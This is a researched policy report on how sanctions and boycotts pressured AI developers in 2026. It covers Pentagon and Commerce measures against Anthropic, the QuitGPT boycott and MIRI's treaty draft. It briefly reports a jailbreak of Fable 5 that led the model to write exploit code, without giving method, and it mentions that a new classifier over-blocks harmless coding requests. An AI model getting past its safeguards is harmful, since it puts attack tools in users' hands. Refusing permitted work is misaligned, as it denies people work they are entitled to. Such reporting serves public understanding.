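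This argument's weakness is that sanctions might not reduce the risk at all. If an American developer stopped work, a foreign one could still cause the same accident later. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. In this case, a limit on American developers alone would have delayed the risk by only a few months, though defenders could use that time to fix their software.

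The cost of a sanction also looks smaller when one considers how an AI accident would affect the industry. A disaster that people blamed on AI would probably lower AI share prices and lead governments to impose restrictions hurriedly. A country that had not imposed a sanction would then suffer much of the economic loss it had hoped to avoid, as well as the damage from the accident.

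## The US government's two measures against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used economic pressure against Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic did not give in to the first measure, but it made concessions within 18 days of the second.

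### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

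In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

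On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military cannot do without it.

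Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

### Whom the label bound

Two laws allow the government to exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage, and to restrict that supplier's role in other contractors' work. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers Pentagon contracts, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can cover all federal contracts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law. Anthropic said the government had never publicly labeled an American company a supply chain risk.

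The Pentagon used both laws, and Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The letters were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label covered Claude only when they used it as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Hegseth's version would have been a secondary sanction inside the United States. Taken literally, it would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power. The district court called Hegseth's version a "secondary boycott", and by the time of the hearing the government's lawyers said it was no longer part of the case,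 according to Lawfare's notes.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 label on 26 March, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had not given Anthropic a chance to respond first.

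The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and it relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic. Lin doubted this too, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract after announcing the ban and the government was still discussing uses of Mythos.

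The appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the 2018 law and in April refused to suspend the label during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised military uses, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

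Lin had found that Anthropic had no access to the copies of Claude in national security systems. That does not fully answer Katsas's concern, because the company could train a later version to refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to treat a company that stated its terms openly as a potential saboteur.

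The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, while Lin's rulings leave other federal agencies free to use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

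### The effect on sales

Anthropic told the courts that the label put hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk, and possibly billions if contractors broadly cut ties. AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists early damage, including a paused $15 million deal and two financial firms that refused to close deals worth a combined $80 million without new terms. Anthropic had reason to stress the worst case because it was asking for urgent help, but these were specific deals with customers outside the military.

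Anthropic was growing much faster than it was losing business. Barbara Booth reported in March that defence contractors were dropping Claude, but also that Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearing $20 billion, up from about $14 billion only weeks earlier. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.5% of that revenue, and even $1 billion in lost sales would have been about 5%.

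The dispute also won Anthropic some customers. The day after Trump's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US ranking, partly because people were leaving ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Investors also raised their valuation of Anthropic, from about $380 billion shortly before the label to $965 billion in May.

In the comparison p × L > G, Anthropic's likely loss was small and its gain from defiance was large. Anthropic said that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it had given in, it could also have lost staff and recruits who had joined because of such commitments.

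The Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities". It had other suppliers, and by May eight companies had agreed to provide AI for its classified networks. Hegseth had ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so these companies have presumably accepted it. Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer restrict much of what the Pentagon does with AI.

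### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to defend their software.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. PYMNTS's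 *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The order technically let Americans keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone and kept its older models online. Checking individual accounts would not have been enough, because many people reach Claude through software that other companies have built on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised the firm's clients to look for foreign staff who might be using the models through such software.

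Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this was the first known export control on a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

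Its legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that access makes distillation possible, but its rules do not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering software as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

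In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as instructions that help a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the department lifted it a week later.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

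In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if it broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds more detailed promises:

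- to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and let them test the fixes
- to provide dedicated teams and compute for joint security research
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard

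Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. More than 99% of the time, it blocks the jailbreak that had worried the government, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The immediate cause was apparently a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one.

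David Sacks, the White House's former senior adviser on AI, said this jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order only after the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour but did not remove the safeguards in general. When the company later tested other models on the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop.

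If Anthropic's tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it. The government may have worried more that someone would extend the technique and unlock the rest of Mythos's abilities, but it has not published evidence for this. Anthropic says government testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That makes the order harder to explain, although strong safeguards can still fall short of what officials want.

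Some observers suspected other motives. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists the Pentagon dispute and a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access without White House permission. Hegseth encouraged suspicion of a vendetta by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies.

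But the government also pressed OpenAI, which agreed in the same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Sacks, Michael and a Politico report cited by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, all say Anthropic refused a similar request. That refusal may therefore explain the difference in treatment as much as old grudges do. Both explanations could be true, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic would have been less patient when it refused.

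### What the order achieved

The order got results much faster than most of the sanctions on states. In 18 days the government obtained a working fix, a promise to report misuse and a say in how Anthropic releases future models. Part of this was not entirely new, because Anthropic had been letting the government test models for almost two years and already wanted a common industry standard. The classifier and Lutnick's threat to reimpose the order were clearly new.

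The government did not publish how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts, so other developers cannot tell whether their own models would pass. Anthropic proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, based partly on how much they add to what weaker models can already do. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low by that measure.

The order also placed no limit on training. It controlled who could use two finished models, and the conditions for lifting it concerned security and cooperation. A developer could avoid most of the order's effect by using a model only for its own research, which proposals for a waiting period aim to slow. Export controls could still hinder such research by barring foreign employees from working with the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a bar might exclude some of the people needed to fix the model's problems, and would make it harder for American laboratories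 to recruit abroad.

### Reactions abroad

The order cut off foreign customers, whose own governments had no part in it. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the European Union to secure its own AI. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. When the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, it approved only American organisations, so these allies had to wait longer.

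Froman compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets. He expects foreigners to choose between American models they could lose at any time and somewhat weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese. The United States wants its allies to build on American technology, so each use of this power works against that aim.

Eighteen days is too short for most companies to replace a supplier, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. Any lasting damage is more likely to show up in later contracts, as customers pay for a second supplier or run an open-weight model on their own servers.

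### Export controls as a standing threat

In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June executive order. That process is officially voluntary and invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

Michael went further in October, the day after the first full meeting of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, of which he is a vice chair. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed export controls were an appropriate way to keep labs in line. He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw Fable 5, and that the Justice Department offered other means of enforcement. He also ruled out any discussion of Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

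The June order probably made such threats more credible to every American laboratory. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline, which may be an early example of a threat working without a sanction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complied but complained that the process was not "optimal".

### The two measures compared

| | Supply-chain label | Export order |
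|---|---|---|
| Sender | Pentagon | Commerce Department |
| Demand | Drop two limits on military use | Withdraw Fable 5 or fix its safeguards, by officials' account |
| Legal force | Excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | Forbids Anthropic to give foreigners access without a licence, under threat of criminal penalties |
| Main loss to Anthropic | Up to $100 million a year from the Pentagon, plus some other deals | Its two newest models, for all customers |
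| In court | One label struck down, the other upheld | Lifted a week after a lawsuit |
| Result | No concession, and one label still in force | New safeguards and commitments in 18 days |

The export order threatened Anthropic with a much larger loss than the Pentagon's measure did, and required much less of the company. Rivals could win over its customers every day that Fable 5 was offline, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could end the loss with a technical fix and more of the kind of cooperation it already favoured, whereas to satisfy the Pentagon it would have had to give up a principle it had defended in public.

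Supporters of such measures can point out that the government acted within hours, while Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. If a model did help people carry out dangerous attacks, waiting for new legislation could be disastrous. An order can also target a single model and end as soon as the developer fixes the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that without broader safety rules, private orders to individual companies may be the only tool the Commerce Department has.

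The same speed makes these tools easy to abuse. Lutnick did not have to publish his evidence, meet a set standard or treat comparable models alike. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Days before the order, Amodei had called for this power, with safeguards against political favouritism.

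Developers also cannot assume that the government will use economic pressure to make AI safer. Within four months, the administration penalised Anthropic first for keeping restrictions on its models and then for having safeguards that officials considered too weak. A laboratory that expects such penalties may work harder to stay on good terms with officials than to keep its own limits, especially limits that inconvenience the government.

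## The consumer boycott of ChatGPT

Many consumers joined QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT, because OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon. At the time, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms. In early March 2026 QuitGPT's organisers claimed more than 2.5 million participants, and OpenAI promised to amend its contract. But the campaign had not set out to limit AI development, and ChatGPT kept gaining users and subscribers.

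### What the organisers wanted

The QuitGPT campaign began in early February 2026 and spread through Reddit, Instagram and its own websites, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that a loose coalition of activists started the campaign in response, and later also objected to OpenAI's deals with federal agencies. The activists asked people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and use another chatbot.

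The organisers of QuitGPT wrote on their website that they wanted to "make an example of ChatGPT" as a warning to companies that help ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and to executives who ally themselves with Trump. They also hoped to "push OpenAI over the edge". Slowing AI development was not the original aim. The stated aims are closer to denial than to coercion, because OpenAI could not end the boycott by meeting them, whereas KAIST's president had been able to end a boycott with one sentence.

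On 27 February, the day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI announced that it would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. This gave people who had never heard of Brockman's donations a reason to stop using ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that by June the campaign was also arguing that OpenAI had too much power and political influence, and that it had issued a statement about the company's plans to go public. These objections are closer to a complaint about AI itself, but they are still not a demand for slower AI development.

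### What a pledge is worth

The organisers' count rose from 17,000 in February to over 700,000, then over 1.2 million, and then 2.5 million in the first week of March. The early figure was the number of people who had signed up. The 2.5 million included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

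People can sign a pledge to boycott ChatGPT and keep their subscription, and many users have no subscription to cancel. Someone who shares a post about the boycott may never have used ChatGPT. News reports often failed to distinguish pledges from cancellations. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported the website's claim that 2.5 million users had already left, but also explained that the count drew on pledges, social media shares and app usage data. *Raving Against the Machine*, a later profile of the campaign, credits it with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

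Even so, one can work out the most that the pledges could have cost OpenAI. On 27 February OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. The Next Web put its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extended over a full year, at about $25 billion that spring. ChatGPT's Plus plan costs $20 a month, the price given by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*. If all 2.5 million participants had paid for Plus and cancelled for a year, then

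lost revenue = 2.5 million × $20 × 12 = $600 million

If they had subscribed only as often as ChatGPT's weekly users in general, about one in 18, the loss would have been far smaller:

| Share of the 2.5 million who cancelled a Plus subscription | Subscriptions lost | Share of consumer subscribers | Revenue lost in a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 million | 5% | $600 million | 2.4% |
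| Half | 1.25 million | 2.5% | $300 million | 1.2% |
| One in 18 | About 140,000 | 0.3% | $33 million | 0.1% |

People who join a campaign against paying for ChatGPT are probably more likely than the average user to have been paying for it, but many of those counted may only have shared a post. So the true loss could be above or below the lowest estimate, but it was almost certainly well below the highest.

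The organisers thought OpenAI was fragile because it spends much more than it earns, but investors have given it a great deal of money to cover its losses. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that rate, it would use up $600 million in about five days.

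### How many users left, and for how long

App data give better evidence that some people left. Lee (2026) published estimates from the market research company Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before. New US downloads fell by 13%, and one-star reviews rose by 775%.

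ChatGPT's daily US users also fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Part of this was probably an ordinary weekend dip, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school. Daily US users were down by only 2% compared with the previous week. Daily users worldwide rose by 3% on Monday, though Americans were still uninstalling the app at a high rate on Tuesday. Lee's figures are percentage changes, so they do not show how many people deleted the app, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

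By December any loss had disappeared from OpenAI's totals. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Faisal points out that the new subscriber figure includes business plans, while the 50 million reported in February did not. Adding February's 9 million business users gives a fairer comparison:

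| | Early 2026 | Around the start of December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Over 900 million | About 1.2 billion | Up by about a third |
| Paying users, consumer and business | Over 59 million | Over 100 million | Up by about 70% |
| Annualised revenue | About $25 billion | About $50 billion | Doubled |

OpenAI might have grown even faster without the boycott. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company missed several monthly sales targets in the spring, and its rate of subscriber defections "remains a challenge". But the report attributes the missed sales to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. OpenAI had already missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed.

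Revenue then stopped growing in the autumn. At the end of November it was roughly the same as two months earlier, and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected. The timing does not fit the boycott as the cause. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that sales had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, months after the surge in uninstalls. The people who described the slowdown to The Wall Street Journal blamed a poor reception for the new GPT-6.2 model and customers who had not increased their spending. Forlini also cites competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic.

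The 20% shortfall is about $12 billion a year, roughly 20 times the most that QuitGPT's 2.5 million pledges could have cost. A disappointing product seems to cost a company much more than a contract that offends its customers.

### The promise on surveillance

The boycott's most plausible result is OpenAI's promise to change its Pentagon contract. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted within days that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the company would amend the contract and that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision".

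The boycott probably contributed to Altman's promise, because he made it while users were leaving and the press was covering the boycott. This fits Brayden King's finding that companies usually concede to stop bad publicity rather than to recover lost sales. But Anthropic had just lost its government business over the same issue, so OpenAI would have faced questions about surveillance even without a boycott.

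It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI conceded. OpenAI kept the deal, and outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon uses AI on classified networks. The contract presumably has the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, so the promise may forbid little that was not already illegal. The promise limits what one customer may do with OpenAI's models, but not how fast the company can build more capable ones.

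### The case for narrow, easy boycotts

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian and the campaign's best-known supporter, argues that the most effective consumer boycotts were narrow and easy. His example, according to Newser's summary of his article for The Guardian, is Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents began refusing to ride the city's buses in 1955 to fight segregation. They chose one target and kept up the boycott for 381 days.

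In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, reprinted in the Irish Examiner, Bregman writes that switching away from ChatGPT takes ten seconds. He tells users of the free version to leave too, because OpenAI can learn from their conversations. Another campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, asks people to cancel services from several technology companies, but recommends QuitGPT to anyone who wants to take only one action.

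A narrow target helps, as Bregman argues, because supporters can remember one company's name and journalists can report whether it has lost customers. An easy action also lets more people take part. A new Claude feature made it easier to leave ChatGPT by importing users' memories from other chatbots.

Montgomery is a poor example of an easy boycott because many people walked miles to work for more than a year. Black residents made up about three-quarters of the bus system's passengers, so their absence was very costly. The boycott ended only after the Supreme Court had ruled against segregation on the buses. QuitGPT's 2.5 million participants would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, even if all of them had used it.

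The sociologist Dana Fisher, who studies protest movements, has made a similar point about QuitGPT. She thinks cancelled subscriptions rarely change a company's behaviour unless they reach a critical mass. If critical mass meant costing OpenAI $4 billion in a year, the amount the developer in the invented example gains by skipping a 60-day wait, about 16.7 million Plus subscribers would have to leave and stay away. That is a third of the consumer subscribers OpenAI had in February, and nearly seven times QuitGPT's count in early March.

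A smaller boycott can still work if the company cares more about its reputation than about the lost revenue, as OpenAI may have done over surveillance. OpenAI could fix the surveillance problem by amending a contract, but a developer would have to care far more about its reputation to give up months of progress while its rivals carried on.

### Where the money goes instead

A consumer who leaves ChatGPT for another leading chatbot moves money from one frontier developer to another. QuitGPT's organisers encouraged this by writing on an early version of their website that many people thought Claude and Google's Gemini were even better than ChatGPT.

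Many people took the advice about Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 2 March Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States across all phone systems. Lee estimates that Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on 27 February and by another 25% the next day. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude at the time, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by about 60%.

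For someone who wants to slow AI development, the boycott's main weakness is that it leaves total spending on frontier AI about the same and can help a smaller developer catch up, which makes the race closer. Claude's new subscribers account for only a small part of Anthropic's later growth, but they helped pay for more capable models.

Switching can still reward a developer for keeping a limit that its rivals reject. Anthropic lost Pentagon business because it kept its restrictions, and consumers who switched to it made up for part of that loss. If developers expect this to happen again, they have more reason to keep such limits. Switching works only when consumers have a good alternative from a developer that behaves better. They could not use it to enforce a pause in training, for example, because no leading developer has paused.

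Consumers also have to keep watching the company they switch to. Gemini's downloads rose a little faster than usual in the days around OpenAI's announcement, but by May Google had also agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Anyone who had left ChatGPT for Gemini over the Pentagon deal was again using a military supplier's product.

### A boycott of the whole field

On 9 September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called on the public to boycott all generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Such a boycott would leave users no rival product to switch to. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan to reduce the risks.

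Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus considers extinction unlikely but worries about engineered diseases, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks current models are a problem because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever, and because developers keep giving them more power anyway.

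Marcus is demanding limits on AI development, which was not one of QuitGPT's original aims. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust. He opposes a permanent ban and would end the boycott once the labs "get their house in order".

Developers would find this demand very hard to meet. There is no agreed test for when AI is trustworthy enough. Marcus also doubts that large language models, which choose their words by probability, could pass one, and suggests the industry may have to start again with more predictable methods. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that would mean giving up nearly everything they sell. In the comparison p × L > G, each company's gain from defiance (G) would therefore be close to the company's entire value.

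Marcus anticipates the objection that China would carry on, and answers that "it is time to make a deal with China". He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that laboratories building something dangerous because China will build it anyway should be very sure that China will. Thompson's point is good, but consumers cannot negotiate with Beijing, and Marcus turned to a boycott because he had lost faith in the government that would have to negotiate. Trump and Xi have since agreed on a regular dialogue and some "minimum guardrails", which fall well short of the pause Marcus wants.

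A boycott of the whole field also gives up the advantages that Bregman describes. Someone who quits ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same afternoon, but quitting generative AI means doing without it, perhaps while colleagues and competitors keep using it. Avoiding AI completely may not even be possible. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, though much of this is not the generative AI that Marcus has in mind.

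Some people who share his fears had already rejected the idea. *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026), a programmer's essay from June, warns that AI could do terrible harm but argues that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". Cecile thinks boycotts might help but would not solve the problem. Marcus is also less certain than his title suggests. He would prefer legislation, and by the end of his essay he calls a boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort".

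Gary Marcus's call does not seem to have produced an organised campaign as large as QuitGPT. On 29 September, the day AI executives signed the White House accord, he argued on American television that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026)).

There also seems to be no representative poll on how many people would give up AI tools to slow their development. Polls about fear of AI are a poor substitute, since people can worry about a technology and still use it every day. A useful poll would ask current subscribers whether they would cancel, for how long, and whether they would then pay for a rival. Even then, some who said they would cancel would not follow through, as some of QuitGPT's supporters presumably did not.

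### Business customers

Consumers provide only part of OpenAI's income. If its 50 million consumer subscribers in February had all paid $20 a month, they would have brought in about $12 billion a year, roughly half of its revenue at the time. Most of the rest came from businesses and software developers. Business customers bring in more revenue and higher profit margins per user, CTV News reports, and OpenAI has made them a priority. The company says its annualised revenue from large business customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

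A single company can put as much financial pressure on a developer as thousands of consumers. Cancelling a contract worth $1 million a year costs OpenAI as much as losing about 4,200 Plus subscribers who pay $20 a month. Two financial firms held up $80 million in deals with Anthropic after the Pentagon's label, although they were not trying to limit AI. It would take about 330,000 people paying $20 a month to spend that much in a year.

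Business customers could use the same method to make AI safer. A bank or hospital could refuse to renew a contract until the developer allowed an outside audit, and publish that condition so that other customers could copy it. The developer would know what to do to keep the business. Customers also have a selfish reason to ask for safeguards, because an unreliable model can harm them directly. Amodei believes that customers already have some influence on developers' safety practices, but businesses do not appear to have organised a boycott to demand safeguards.

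Business customers are much less likely to help enforce a slower pace of development. They buy AI to save time or money, and most would have to rebuild software or retrain staff to switch suppliers. When they consider switching, they tend to look for a better product. One early tester of GPT-6.2 praised some of its abilities but still recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. If a developer held back its best model for months, many of its customers would probably move to a rival that did not, unless the law made every developer wait.

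## Sanctions clauses in proposed treaties and laws to limit AI

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would hold many countries to the same limits on AI, and three of them rely on trade restrictions or sanctions. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, would start with the United States and China. A second would start with middle powers, countries such as Japan or Canada that have influence but little chance of winning an AI race. Under a third, countries would refuse to trade in AI with any country whose rules fell short of a common standard. No government has adopted any of them.

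### An agreement led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have members ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those that use more than 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so the agreement would keep new training runs well below the frontier. Members would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings and ban research into better training methods.

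A member accused of cheating by another has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The complainant can then turn to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can send inspectors, whom the accused member must admit within 24 hours. If the council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

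Protective Actions include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any member may take them against any country, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. The member should first try measures such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it may skip these in an emergency. Sanctions usually take years to work and a training run takes months, so a member could often claim that it had no time for sanctions.

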